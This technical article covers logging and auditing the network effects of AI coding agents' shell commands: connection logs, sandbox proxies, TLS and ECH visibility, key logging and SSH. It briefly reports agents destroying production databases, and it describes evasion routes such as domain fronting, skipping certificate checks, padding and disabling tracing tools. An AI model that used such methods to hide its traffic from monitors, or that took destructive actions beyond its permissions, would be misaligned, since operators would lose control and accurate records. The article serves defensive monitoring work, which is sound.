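# Recording the outbound network effects of AI agents' shell commands: connection logs and egress proxies

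## How a shell command changes another machine

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model use a computer to do software work. To fix a failing test, the model reads the relevant files, edits them and runs commands until the test passes. Most of this work affects only the machine where the agent runs, but some commands change other machines. They may open an issue on a project's bug tracker, move a branch on a code-hosting service, or upload a package that strangers then install.

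To find out afterwards what an agent changed on other machines, an operator can look at the traffic between the agent and the outside. A connection log lists who connected to what, when, for how long and with how many bytes. An egress proxy is a program that all traffic leaving the agent's environment should pass through. If it can decrypt that traffic, it can also record the content of each request. There is little research on either so far. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) sorted 39 papers by their main mechanism and put one under the control of outgoing network traffic and one under the tracing of what an agent executed. It put each paper in only one category, so the count misses work that covers these subjects in passing.

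### The agent and its shell

The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools and runs them. A course page from the University of Maryland describes a cycle in which the model proposes an action, the harness executes it, and the result goes back to the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, part of the manual for one such agent, describes chains of dozens of actions. A session is one run of an agent on one task, including all the commands it started.

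The most important tool here is the shell, the program behind a terminal window. It takes a line of text, starts the programs that the line names, and returns what they print. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, calls it the most powerful tool a coding agent has, because it lets the agent do anything its user could do by running a command. That can include destroying production data. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased the production database of the company PocketOS in 2026, along with the backup on the same volume.

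A shell command returns little information about what it changed. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of a shell tool that the model sees. The tool runs the command and returns its printed output and an exit code (a number that signals success or failure). If the command is still running after 120 seconds, or another limit set by the model, the tool kills it and returns the output printed so far. The description lists network calls among the possible side effects and warns that the harness does not include side effects in its list of changed files. It recommends `git status` for finding out what changed, but `git status` reports only on the local copy of a project, so it will not show an issue that the command opened on a tracker. Killing the command also does not undo requests it has already sent.

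The text of the command is a poor guide too. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes old build output in one project but deletes the source code and the repository's history in another with a different Makefile. They also recorded a case in which a script with the harmless name `check-deps.py` read a file of credentials and then tried to reach three network endpoints, sixteen times each, although neither the file nor the endpoints appeared in the command line.

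### Clients, servers and what lies between them

Programs on different machines exchange data over connections. On the web, they follow the rules of HTTP, whose parts are defined in the current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke). A client is a program that opens a connection to send requests, and a server is a program that accepts connections and responds to requests. A connection can carry one request or many. Each request has a method, which specifies the action the client wants, and a target, which identifies what the action applies to. A request may also carry content. The response has a status code and usually content. In the standard's example, `curl`, a command-line program for sending web requests, asks for a small text file with the method GET, and the server returns the code 200 (OK), a few facts about the file, and the file's 51 bytes.

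An HTTP GET request asks for a copy of something. A POST request submits something, which often changes state on the server, according to *HTTP request methods* on MDN, a reference site for web developers. A write request asks the remote system to change something, and all other requests are reads. This distinction depends on what the client asked for, so a read can still have side effects. A server may log or count it, as MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* points out. *ShellVis* (2026), a paper about trying out shell scripts safely, adds that careless GET requests can run up a bill with a paid service or exceed its rate limits.

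HTTPS is HTTP over an encrypted connection, normally TLS. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and a machine along the way can relay the traffic without being able to read it. A proxy is a program that the client chooses, usually through local configuration, to receive its requests and forward them. For HTTPS, the client commonly asks the proxy for a tunnel. The proxy then connects to the named server and passes bytes in both directions without interpreting them. A log is a file to which a program adds a dated entry each time something happens. A proxy that only tunnels can log little beyond the server's name and the volume of traffic.

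### What counts as an outbound effect

An outbound effect is a change to a system outside the agent's environment, caused by something the agent's commands send. A new issue on a tracker is an outbound effect, but a downloaded package is not, since its files land on the agent's own disk. Strictly, the definition also covers a new line in a server's access log. Such a line rarely matters, but it can, for example when a read request includes a password in its URL.

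*Cordon* (2026), a design that groups an agent's actions into transactions, makes a similar distinction. Its local mutations, such as file writes, can be undone within the transaction. Its "effect objects", such as network requests, issue updates and messages, make information or behaviour visible outside, and releasing them may be irreversible. This category is broader than changes to remote state, because it includes every network request and even the agent's final answer to the user.

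Suppose an agent's command opens an issue on a tracker, and the operator then restores the agent's disk from a snapshot, a saved copy of its earlier state. The agent's files revert, but the issue remains because it is stored in the tracker's database on another machine. Recovery tools built for agents have the same limit. AgentRewind (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier point by restoring the project's directory tree and the text the model was working from, but its documentation excludes network requests and calls to external services. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's checkpoints likewise exclude databases, APIs and deployments, and they track edits made by the agent's file-editing tools but not changes that shell commands make to local files.

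Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in a container (an isolated environment on the same machine), examines the effects and then keeps or discards the result. They switched off the container's network because discarding the container cannot undo anything that has left it. They argue that a system could safely allow approved destinations such as package registries, because whatever a registry returns lands in the container and is discarded with it. This is true of downloads, but registries also accept uploads, which remain after the container is discarded.

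Returning to an earlier checkpoint can make things worse if the agent's memory goes back too, because the agent may then open the same issue again. AgentRewind reduces this risk by taking the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of rerunning them, and by having the agent summarize the attempt it is abandoning. But any issue the agent opened during that attempt still exists, and the agent will know of it only if the summary includes it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes agents that repeat their side effects after a restart, including irreversible ones.

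The network is the natural place to look for such effects. Rashidi describes a sandbox for browser agents whose designers chose to work at the level of HTTP because any change an agent makes to a website has to reach the site's servers through a network request.

### Four events that a careless log merges

When an agent posts an issue, four things can happen in turn, and each can happen without the next.

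The agent's machine sends bytes. This is the only one of the four that a recorder on the agent's side can observe directly. A log that shows bytes going out to the tracker doesn't prove that the tracker accepted the request. Under HTTP, a server may answer before it has read the whole request. A client with a very large upload can even announce its size and wait before sending it, and the server can refuse immediately for lack of a valid login.

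The request goes to the server. If there is a proxy in the path, the proxy receives it first, and the request may never reach the server. Fielding and colleagues draw a chain with three intermediaries, in which a message passes through four separate connections, any of which can fail.

The server commits a change, which here means storing the issue. It can receive a request and reject it, or store the issue but fail to get its response back to the client. According to the HTTP standard, the protocol "cannot be defined in terms of what occurs behind the interface", so a response is only the server's report of what it did. That report is usually right, but it can differ from what the server stored.

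Other people and systems act on the change. For example, a maintainer reads the issue and starts work on it, or an automated system detects a new commit and builds the software. HTTP does not require anyone to tell the agent about these later actions.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) makes much the same separation in formal terms for agents that call outside services. Its histories separate the attempts, the external effects and the caller's partial observations of those effects, with another term for whatever an outside party produces. When a timeout occurs inside the service's own process, the caller cannot confirm the outcome.

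### An example session

The following session is invented, and simpler than a real one would be.

- (A) `curl` reads a status page.
- (B) A script sends a POST request to a tracker to open a new issue. No answer arrives, so the script opens a new connection and sends the request again.
- (C) `git push` updates the branch `fix-login` on a code-hosting service. One request asks which commits the service already has, and another uploads the new commits and asks the service to move the branch.
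- (D) `npm publish` uploads version 1.4.2 of a package to a public registry.
- (E) A Python script makes 40 calls to a service's API (the interface it offers to programs), all over one connection. Of these, 37 read data and 3 change it.

| Step | Connections | Requests | Write requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: status page | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: new issue, with retry | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C: `git push` | 1 | 2 | 1 |
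| D: `npm publish` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E: API script | 1 | 40 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 46 | 7 |

In step B, the script sent the issue twice and got no answer to the first attempt, so the tracker may now hold two issues, one, or none. MDN's *Idempotent* explains that a client can safely repeat a PUT or a DELETE when it is unsure whether the first attempt arrived, because several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. POST carries no such guarantee. Duplicates can also occur without a script causing them. IETF's *Retrying HTTP Requests*, a draft from the body that standardises internet protocols, distinguishes between retries that a user starts, retries that client software makes by itself, and replays lower in the network, of which the nearest client may have no indication.

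*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of agents that perform the same action twice, includes sensible rules for the agent, which must not assume that a timeout means failure and must check whether the earlier attempt took effect before sending, charging or deploying anything again. This check can mislead. On one of the study's four social platforms, posts take up to three minutes to appear in the list of posts, so an agent that looks after ten seconds may find nothing and post a duplicate. Services can prevent such duplicates by accepting an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request and reuses on a retry so that the server recognises the repeat. Only one of the four platforms honours such a key.

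For each of the seven write requests, a good record would have to show what was sent, where it went, and whether it took effect. To show what was sent, the record needs the title and text of the issue for B, and for E it must distinguish the 3 calls that changed something from the 37 that did not. The host name only partly identifies the destination, so the record also needs the repository and branch for C, and the package and version for D. To show whether a request took effect, the record needs the server's response or, failing that, the remote system's own history, which is the only evidence available for the first attempt in B.

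What can be done about a change to another machine depends largely on who controls the changed state. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for running agents under human supervision, classes a side effect as irreversible when the agent's runtime cannot restore the earlier state on its own, and gives posting to a public channel and deleting a file from someone else's store as examples. By that test all seven writes are irreversible, although the tracker's staff could quickly delete an issue. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) says that when an agent has started virtual machines or triggered a payment by mistake, what remains is an identifier for the request and the option of compensation, meaning a new action that offsets the old one without erasing it. The paper calls for external services to accept an identifier for each task and to revert everything done under it on demand.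 It observes that most existing services were designed for human clients, who send few requests, most of them correct.

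## Connection logs: hosts, times and byte counts

A connection log normally has one entry for each network connection, listing the two endpoints, the opening time, the duration and the bytes sent each way. The system that carries the traffic already has this information, so a connection log is usually the easiest record for an operator to get.

Each end of a connection has an IP address, which identifies a machine on the network, and a port. The port is a number the machine uses to pass traffic to the right program. HTTPS servers normally use port 443. The client's port is usually an arbitrary high number, useful mainly for telling apart connections between the same machines.

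An IP address often doesn't identify the site a command contacted. A hosting company may serve thousands of sites from one address, and one site may use many addresses that change from day to day. A host name such as `tracker.example` is more useful, but packet headers contain addresses rather than names, so the recorder has to find the name elsewhere. It can get the name from the client's request to a proxy, from the earlier lookup that turned the name into an address, or from the server name that most clients send unencrypted when they start a TLS connection.

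The byte counts show which way the data went. Knowing who opened the connection isn't enough to tell, because an agent's machine opens it both to download a file and to upload one. Two recorders rarely report exactly the same counts, because one may include the addressing information on each packet and the other may not. Many formats also have an outcome field, such as "allowed", "refused" or "closed normally", which describes the connection and not the requests inside it.

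### Three places to record a connection

Connections can be logged in the network itself. Amazon's VPC Flow Logs record traffic at the virtual network card of a machine in Amazon's cloud. A record in the default format has the two addresses and ports, the number of packets and bytes, the start and end of a time window, and whether the firewall rules accepted or rejected the traffic, but no host name. Each record covers one direction of traffic and, by default, up to ten minutes, so an ordinary connection produces at least two records and a long one produces more.

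Zeek, an open-source program that reads a copy of a network's traffic, writes one line per connection to a file called `conn.log`, with the start time, the duration and the number of bytes each side sent. Each line also has a short code for how the connection went, such as `SF` for one that opened and closed normally or `S0` for an attempt that got no answer. Zeek writes the server name from the TLS connection to a separate file, and a shared identifier links the two entries.

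The second place is a proxy. Squid, a widely used one, writes a line for each request with the time, the elapsed milliseconds, the client's address, a result code, a byte count, the method and the URL. When a client asks for an HTTPS tunnel, the method is CONNECT and the URL is only a host name and port, which Squid gets directly from the client's request. The default line's only byte count is for data that Squid sent back to the client, so a large upload and a small one can produce similar lines. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for outbound effects, and an administrator has to change the log format to fill it.

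The third place is the sandbox, a restricted environment in which an agent's commands run. Many sandboxes send traffic through a proxy that checks each destination against a list of permitted hosts. The proxy's logs mainly record its decisions, giving the host, the rule that applied and whether the connection was allowed. They tend to omit how much data was transferred.

### What a successful CONNECT means

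A client asks a proxy for a tunnel with a short request such as `CONNECT tracker.example:443`. Once the proxy has connected to that host, it returns a status code, normally 200. The client and the host then set up TLS and exchange their HTTP messages inside the tunnel. Squid writes one log line for the whole exchange, with the result `TCP_TUNNEL/200`.

That 200 is the proxy's answer to CONNECT. Inside the tunnel, the tracker may have answered 201 (created), 401 (not logged in) or 500 (server error), and Squid's log line would be the same each time. The TLS set-up can also fail after the proxy has answered, for instance because the client rejects the server's certificate. Then the client never sends an HTTP request, but the line still has a 200. In step B of the example session, where a script posted an issue, got no answer and tried again, both attempts would appear as successes.

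NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* documents the logs of OpenShell, the company's software for running agents in sandboxes. Its example of the full record for a permitted tunnel has the status "Success" and the message "CONNECT allowed api.github.com:443". The record contains nothing about a request to GitHub, so the status doesn't show whether one succeeded.

A failed CONNECT shows that no request went through that tunnel. OpenShell returns 403 when its policy forbids the destination and 502 when it cannot reach the server. With plain HTTP, the proxy handles each unencrypted request itself, so it can log the full URL, and the logged status is normally the server's own response.

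OpenShell can also log individual HTTPS requests when it can read them. In one of NVIDIA's sample logs, one line records `curl` opening a connection to GitHub's API, and a second line, 72 milliseconds later, gives the method GET and the full URL. Both lines contain the word ALLOWED, which means that OpenShell's policy permitted the connection and the request. It doesn't show how GitHub responded.

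### The example session in six lines

The session in the previous section opened six connections. A recorder that combined the best features of these formats would log them roughly as follows, with invented hosts, times and byte counts:

```
#  start     seconds  destination             sent  received  status
1  10:02:11      0.3  status.example:443       900     6,200  200
2  10:04:40     30.0  tracker.example:443    2,900     4,100  200
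3  10:05:12      0.6  tracker.example:443    2,900     5,300  200
4  10:09:03      2.4  git.example:443       48,700     6,900  200
5  10:12:30      3.1  registry.example:443 212,400     4,800  200
6  10:15:02     41.7  api.example:443       38,600   164,000  200
```

The agent's commands contacted five hosts, whose own records might show a change. The connections on lines 4 and 5 sent far more data than they received, which suggests uploads. If the harness also logs when each command started and finished, the operator can match each line to a command, as long as the commands ran one at a time and none left a program running in the background.

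Lines 2 and 3 look like a retry. They have the same destination and the same number of bytes sent, and the second connection opened two seconds after the first closed. The second received 1,200 more bytes, about the size of a short response, so the first attempt probably got through the TLS set-up but never received an answer. The log cannot show whether the tracker stored the issue the first time, which the operator needs to know before deleting a duplicate.

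Other events could have left much the same lines:

| Line | What happened | What else would look similar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A read of a status page | One short request that deleted a record |
| 2 | A new issue, with no answer | The same, whether or not the tracker stored the issue |
| 4 | A push to the branch `fix-login` | A push of the same commits to `main`, or a push that the service rejected |
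| 5 | Publication of version 1.4.2 | An upload of another package of the same size, or one that the registry refused |
| 6 | 37 reads and 3 writes | 40 reads, or one request that uploaded a file and received a large reply |

The most dangerous confusion, shown in line 1, is between reading something and deleting it. A delete request needs little more than a method and a path, so it is about as long as a request to read the same thing. Byte counts are therefore useful for spotting large uploads but unreliable for spotting destructive commands.

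Git has the same problem. A push with many new commits stands out in the log, but a push of a one-line fix sends little more data than a fetch, since a fetching client may list the commits it already has. A push that only removes work, such as one that deletes a branch, uploads no commits, so it is hardly visible in the log.

The 40 calls in line 6 averaged 965 bytes sent and 4,100 received, but calculating those averages requires knowing the number of calls. The timing of individual packets might reveal a regular back-and-forth, but a connection log discards that timing and keeps the totals.

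### What agent products record

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. When a user turns it on, the operating system lets the agent's shell commands reach the network only through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says that this proxy decides by the host name the client asks for and, by default, does not decrypt TLS. An earlier edition said that the proxy did not inspect TLS traffic and mentioned no exceptions. The newer one describes an experimental setting, `network.tlsTerminate`, that makes the proxy decrypt traffic in order to protect passwords and access tokens. A command sees only a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value on the way out. The setting does not add any content filtering.

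When the proxy refuses a connection, Claude Code includes the host in the command's result, so the refusal appears in the session history. Anthropic tells users who want a log of permitted traffic to replace the built-in proxy with their own, but Claude Code's domain lists, approval prompts and check for local addresses then no longer apply to traffic through the replacement. A company proxy further along the route avoids this problem, because Claude Code applies its own list of permitted hosts before tunnelling the connection through the company's proxy, which can log the CONNECT requests.

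Docker Sandboxes run agents in isolated environments on a developer's machine and log their network requests. According to Docker's *Monitoring policies*, the command `sbx policy log` prints one row per host, with the sandbox, the host, the route through the proxy, the matching rule, the time of the last request and a count. In Docker's sample, `registry.npmjs.org` has a count of 18, which could be 18 downloads, or 17 downloads and the publication of a package. The example session would fill five rows, and the tracker's row would show only the time of the second attempt.

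A connection log may be short even when the proxy can read the traffic. Docker's *Network policies* describes a predecessor of `sbx` whose proxy decrypted HTTPS by default to enforce policies and add login details to requests. Its log still consisted of totals per host.

Companies that pay for Docker's governance service get more detailed logs, with a separate record for each policy decision, according to Docker's *Audit logs*. A record can include the user, sandbox, destination, rule and decision. If the company's policy authorizes HTTP requests one by one, a further record includes the method and path. In the example session, such a policy could separate the 3 write requests in step E from the 37 reads, if the API uses different methods for them.

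These records are easy to misread because one can have the decision "deny" for a connection that went ahead. Docker's `audit` enforcement mode records what the policy decided but does not enforce it. Docker's own sample of a blocked request has the mode `audit`, which by that definition would not have blocked anything.

Approval records can make it look as if a request went through when it may not have. If a policy requires a person's approval for a destination, Docker blocks the request and logs it, then writes a second record when the person approves. The approval applies only to later requests, and Docker does not resend the blocked one. One of Docker's sample records is an approval for a POST to `/v1/items` on an API. Someone searching the records for write requests might count it as a change to the remote system, although it proves only that a person gave permission.

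OpenShell also logs the program that made each connection. A typical line in NVIDIA's documentation reads `ALLOWED /usr/bin/curl(58) -> api.github.com:443`, followed by the policy that permitted it. The number in brackets identifies the running process. A reader can therefore tell a `curl` connection from a `git` connection to the same host, which is not possible with a log of hosts alone. The program name is less useful when a general-purpose program runs other software. For example, the package manager npm runs inside Node, a program that runs JavaScript, so its connections may appear under `node`. Recording the program that started Node can help. One of NVIDIA's refusal messages does this, listing both `/usr/bin/node` and the program that started it, `/usr/local/bin/claude`.

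OpenShell writes these one-line entries by default. NVIDIA's *Observability Overview* describes two optional ways to get the full record, a file and an export to a central collector. OpenShell starts a new log file each day and keeps three, so the operator has to plan for storage.

Microsoft's product is the newest of the four. Foundry runs agents on Microsoft's servers, and *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) introduced a preview of outbound controls that Microsoft does not yet intend for production. In its example, an agent that handles invoices needs one service for finance and one for vendors, so the policy permits those two host names and denies everything else. The operator first runs the agent in Audit mode to observe its real calls, then in Enforced mode to check that other destinations are unreachable. Because the rules match host names, this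 tests whether the agent connects to the right hosts, but not what it does there. Imam notes that Foundry separately allows the connections its own platform needs, so even an enforced "deny" does not stop every connection.

The sandbox logs and the network logs have nearly opposite gaps:

| Format | One entry for each | Host name | Program | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPC Flow Logs, default | Direction and time window | No | No | One direction |
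| Zeek `conn.log` | Connection | In a separate file | No | Both directions |
| Squid, HTTPS, default | Tunnel | Yes | No | Towards the client |
| Docker, `sbx policy log` | Host | Yes | No | No |
| Docker, audit records | Policy decision | Yes | No | No |
| NVIDIA, OpenShell | Connection attempt | Yes | Yes | No |

An operator who wants the host, the program and the volume therefore needs two recorders. Matching their entries takes some care when there is a proxy, because the agent's connection to the proxy and the proxy's connection to the server are separate and usually have different port numbers. The time and destination are often enough to match the entries, unless several connections to one host open at the same moment.

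### The case for metadata alone

Some operators will choose to keep only this kind of record, and there are four arguments for doing so.

A connection log takes little storage. The six lines above take up about 400 bytes and describe about 500,000 bytes of traffic. The gap is much wider in a session that installs software, where hundreds of megabytes of downloads may add only a few lines. A small log is also easier to keep until someone notices a problem, which may take months. But investigating the problem takes more work, because the operator has to find out from each of the five remote hosts what happened. Some hosts may keep no history, or their owners may refuse to share it.

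A connection log holds few secrets, but it is still sensitive. A CONNECT line has no passwords, messages or file contents. Even Docker's records of individual requests omit the query string, the part of a URL after the question mark, where some services put access tokens. However, Docker's audit records include the user's name and email address, so together they show when a person was working and on what. Host names can also be revealing if a company names a server after a customer or an unannounced product. A malicious program can even put stolen data in a host name by requesting something like `stolen-password.attacker.example`, which leaves a copy of the secret in the log along with evidence of the theft.

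Collecting flow records breaks no client, because the network gathers them without changing the traffic. A tunnelling proxy can break clients if it is the only route out. Anthropic warns that plain `ssh` and most database drivers ignore proxy settings, so they cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, even to a permitted host. An operator who only wants a log could avoid these failures by leaving other routes open, but the log would then be less complete.

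A proxy that decrypts traffic works only if clients trust its certificate. Anthropic documents several settings for adding a certificate to Claude Code, along with a workaround for proxies that mishandle compressed requests. Some programs accept only a particular certificate (known as pinning), and for those Docker offered a bypass that tunnels the traffic without reading it. Logging only metadata avoids these problems because it doesn't require decryption.

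The strongest argument for a connection log is that it can prove an agent's commands did not connect to a host. If the recorder covers all traffic and has no entry for that host, recording content would add nothing to the proof. Docker's design is meant to support this kind of conclusion. According to Docker's *Local policy*, traffic can leave a sandbox only through the proxy on the developer's machine. TCP connections such as SSH need an explicit rule, and the sandbox blocks UDP and ICMP. The proof requires complete coverage, which a recorder does not provide if commands can bypass it or if it drops entries under load, as NVIDIA says OpenShell's log files can.

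Byte counts can also rule out large uploads to a host the agent did contact. If the agent sent 38,600 bytes to `api.example` in total, it did not upload a 200-megabyte database there, whatever the requests contained. The sandbox logs in the table have no byte counts, so they cannot rule out such an upload.

Even complete logs may not prove that an agent never contacted a host. To check flow records, the operator has to know every address the host used, and an entry for a shared address does not show which site the agent reached. A proxy that identifies hosts by name relies on the name the client supplies. Anthropic warns of domain fronting, in which a program asks for a tunnel to a permitted host and then, inside the encrypted connection, addresses its request to a different site served by the same provider. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to do this by accident, so a host's absence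 from the log is good evidence that the agent did not contact it by mistake, but weaker evidence against an attack.

The agent can also affect a host without connecting to it. A push to a code-hosting service may start an automated build that deploys the software to a production server. The agent's log would have a line for the code-hosting service but none for the production server.

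## What TLS hides from a recorder

Instead of a connection log, an operator could keep a full copy of every packet that the agent's machine sends and receives. TLS encrypts HTTPS requests and responses, so for this traffic the copy adds only the readable first messages of each connection and the exact size and time of the encrypted messages that follow.

### A TLS 1.3 connection from the middle

In TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, a connection starts with a handshake in which the client and server agree on keys and the server proves its identity (Rescorla, *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*). The IETF published this specification in July 2026 as a minor update that keeps the old version number.

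In the second attempt to open an issue in step B of the example session, the script's machine first opens a network connection, which reveals the two addresses and ports. The client then sends an unencrypted message called the ClientHello. It contains a random number, the TLS versions and ciphers the client supports, one half of a key exchange, and usually the server name, here `tracker.example`. The server replies with an unencrypted ServerHello, which contains its choices and the other half of the key exchange. Both sides use the two halves and their own private values to compute the same keys, which an observer who has only the two halves cannot do.

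TLS encrypts everything after the ServerHello. The server sends its certificate and a signature proving that it holds the matching private key. The client checks both, finishes the handshake and sends its HTTP request. The recorder therefore cannot read the method (POST), the path, the login token in the headers, the title and text of the issue, or the tracker's status code and response.

Error messages are encrypted too. A client that rejects the server's certificate normally sends an alert with the reason, such as an expired certificate or an unknown issuer, but the recorder captures only a short encrypted message and the end of the connection.

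In TLS 1.2, which many servers still accept, the server sends its certificate unencrypted, so a recorder can read the host names it covers. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, leaving the recorder only the name the client asked for in its ClientHello. That name matches the certificate when the client checks certificates properly, as `curl` and `git` do by default. A malicious program can skip the check, ask for a permitted name and connect to an attacker's address. The recorder could open its own connection to that address and check the certificate, but the server might present a different one to the program.

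| | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 | TLS 1.3 with an encrypted hello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses and ports | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Server name | Readable | Readable | Only the hosting provider's name |
| Server's certificate | Readable | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Method, path, headers, body, status | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Sizes and timing | Readable | Readable | Readable |

A client that has connected to a server before can resume with a key from the earlier connection and send a request with its first message, before the server replies. This saves time, but TLS alone doesn't stop an attacker on the network from copying those packets and sending them again. The server could then carry out a request twice even though a recorder near the client logged it only once. Rescorla's text therefore forbids clients to send anything this way that would be unsafe to repeat, and forbids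 TLS software to turn the feature on unless the application asks for it.

### Encrypted Client Hello

The server name is the most useful part of the handshake for a recorder, and Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides it. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, by Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, describes a design in which the client writes two hello messages, an inner one with the real server name and an outer one that normally shows the name of the provider hosting the site. The client encrypts the inner hello with a public key that the site publishes, usually in the domain name system (DNS), which also turns host names into addresses. It then places the encrypted inner hello inside the outer one.

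If the tracker in the example used ECH, a recorder that relied on server names would log `provider.example` for both attempts in step B. It would log the same name for every other ECH site behind that provider, so the operator would know that the agent had contacted one of the provider's customers, but not which one to ask about a duplicate issue.

A recorder may still get the name from an unencrypted DNS lookup or from the client's CONNECT request to a proxy. But the proxy can no longer check that name against the one inside the tunnel, and this check defends against some forms of domain fronting.

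The IETF published ECH as a Proposed Standard, the first level of its standards track, on 3 March 2026. ECH requires TLS 1.3 and works only for sites that publish a key. Chrome and Firefox turned it on in 2023, and `curl` added it in 2024 as an experimental option. Shell commands will therefore probably use ECH less often than people's browsers do, unless the agent runs a browser to test web pages.

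An operator can refuse connections that use ECH, or accept them without learning the server name. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox that runs each agent job in its own small virtual machine and sends its traffic through a proxy that refuses such connections. The refused command fails without revealing the name, because the standard forbids a client to fall back to an unencrypted hello just because a connection failed. Otherwise, an attacker could trigger the fallback at will.

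Refusing every ClientHello with an ECH field would also block connections whose names are readable. When a client that supports ECH has no key for a site, the standard recommends that it send a dummy ECH field of random bytes and put the real name in the usual place. An observer normally cannot tell the dummy from a real one unless the server asks for a second ClientHello, because the client then repeats the dummy unchanged.

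Preventing ECH is usually better than refusing it. Rescorla and colleagues mention company policies that turn it off in the client. An operator who controls the agent's DNS lookups can also remove the ECH keys from the answers, so the client has no key to use for ECH.

A proxy that decrypts traffic without supporting ECH can cause an extra connection. If the client accepts the proxy's certificate for the provider's name, it treats ECH as switched off, closes the connection and opens another with a readable hello. The log then has two connections for one request, which resembles the retry in step B, but there is no risk of a duplicate issue because the client sends no request on the first connection.

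### Inferences from sizes and timing

TLS sends data in records, and the length of each record is readable. With the cipher that the TLS 1.3 standard requires software to support, a record is 17 bytes longer than its content. A recorder that keeps every packet can therefore often work out the exact length of a request.

This would help with step E, in which a Python script made 40 calls over one connection. The recorder might record 37 requests of 900 bytes and 3 of 1,500, each followed by a response. Together with 800 bytes for the handshake, these requests would account for the 38,600 bytes in the log. The operator might guess that the three long requests were the writes, since writes usually have a body and reads usually don't. The guess would be right in this case, but 37 short deletions and 3 long searches would produce the same pattern.

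Exact lengths don't separate reads from deletions either. `GET /issues/1042` and `DELETE /issues/7` both have 16 characters, so with the same headers they produce records of the same length.

Rescorla notes that this kind of traffic analysis is particularly easy when there are few possible messages, for example when a video server hosts a fixed collection. Package downloads are similar, because anyone can look up file sizes in a public registry and the size of a response may identify the package. New issues and commits are harder to identify because no public list of their sizes exists. The method therefore works best on downloads, which matter least to an operator looking for outbound effects. But if the session history contains the text of an issue, a request of the right length makes it more likely that the agent sent that text.

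Timing can show that a server took unusually long to answer, but not why.

This kind of inference depends on assumptions that may be false. In the six-line log, the second attempt in step B received 1,200 more bytes than the first, which suggested that only the second got a response. That comparison assumes the server sent its certificate both times, but a server omits the certificate when a client resumes an earlier session. If the second attempt had resumed a session and the certificate took up 3,000 bytes, it would have received only about 2,300 bytes, well below the 4,100 of the failed first attempt. A recorder that keeps the ServerHello can catch this particular error, because that message shows whether the server accepted the earlier key.

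Either side can also pad its records with extra bytes that an observer cannot tell from content. Rescorla warns that strong defences against traffic analysis are likely to slow connections and add traffic, so most ordinary software has little reason to pad heavily. But a program designed to hide an upload could make many small requests look alike, or send padding when it has nothing else to send. A recorder that can read the request can log the word `DELETE` and the path despite any padding.

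### Where the plaintext exists

TLS encrypts data so that only the two ends of a connection can read it. To capture the text of the issue, a recorder has to run inside the client, at the server, or at a proxy that terminates TLS, meaning one that the client accepts as the server.

A client program has the request in readable form before passing it to its TLS library. `curl -v` prints the headers it sends and receives, and a tracing tool can intercept a program's calls to the library. Each method covers only the programs it was designed for. An agent can write a script that uses a different library, and a script running with the same permissions as the tracing tool may be able to switch the tool off. The harness also records the command, but that record contains the text of the issue only if the command did. In step B a script wrote the request, so the command might have been only `python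 report_bug.py`.

The TLS connection ends at whichever machine decrypts the request. With a large hosting provider, this may be the provider's machine, which then passes the request to the tracker over a separate connection. The agent's operator normally controls neither machine and has to ask whoever runs them for records.

### Logging the client's keys

The operator can also record the encrypted traffic and have the client save its keys. *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* (Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) documents a file format that several TLS libraries had already adopted informally. The operator typically sets the environment variable `SSLKEYLOGFILE` to a file name, and the client adds its secrets to that file as it creates them. Each line contains a label for the type of secret, the random number from the ClientHello and the secret itself. A program such as Wireshark uses the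 random number to match the secrets to a connection in the stored packets, then decrypts that connection. The format also works with ECH, so the operator can recover the hidden name.

Key logging requires cooperation from every client. Python's standard library reads the SSLKEYLOGFILE environment variable when it creates its default settings, while Node expects a command-line option. Some programs support neither, and Thomson and colleagues advise developers to leave key logging out of the software they release. The recorder must also keep the packets, including the handshake, because the key log file doesn't record which cipher the connection used. Installing packages can therefore add hundreds of megabytes to the recording. Gaps are easy to detect, though, because if the random number in a stored ClientHello has no line in the file, the operator cannot read that connection.

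Anyone who has the key log file and the stored packets can read every connection the file covers. While a connection is still open, an attacker can also use the keys to alter its data. With TLS 1.2, an attacker can use the logged secret to resume the connection and impersonate either side.

For these reasons, Thomson and colleagues restrict the format to systems in which TLS protects only test data, and say that production systems must not use it. An agent that pushes to a real repository with a real access token does not meet that condition. Key logging is suitable for finding out what an agent does against a test server, but is a poor choice for recording real outbound effects.

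### SSH and QUIC

Some traffic does not use HTTPS. For example, Git can reach a code-hosting service over SSH, which has its own encryption. If step C had used SSH, the log would show port 22 instead of 443. A recorder could read the software versions both sides announce and the server's public host key, but no server name. The host key can identify the service, because companies such as GitHub publish theirs.

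SSH encrypts the login and the command that Git asks the server to run, which is `git-receive-pack` for a push or `git-upload-pack` for a fetch, followed by the repository path. The recorder cannot record the repository, the branch, or whether the client was pushing or fetching, although a large upload suggests a push. A proxy that decrypts TLS cannot decrypt SSH, but an SSH proxy could recover these details if the client accepted the proxy's host key in place of the service's.

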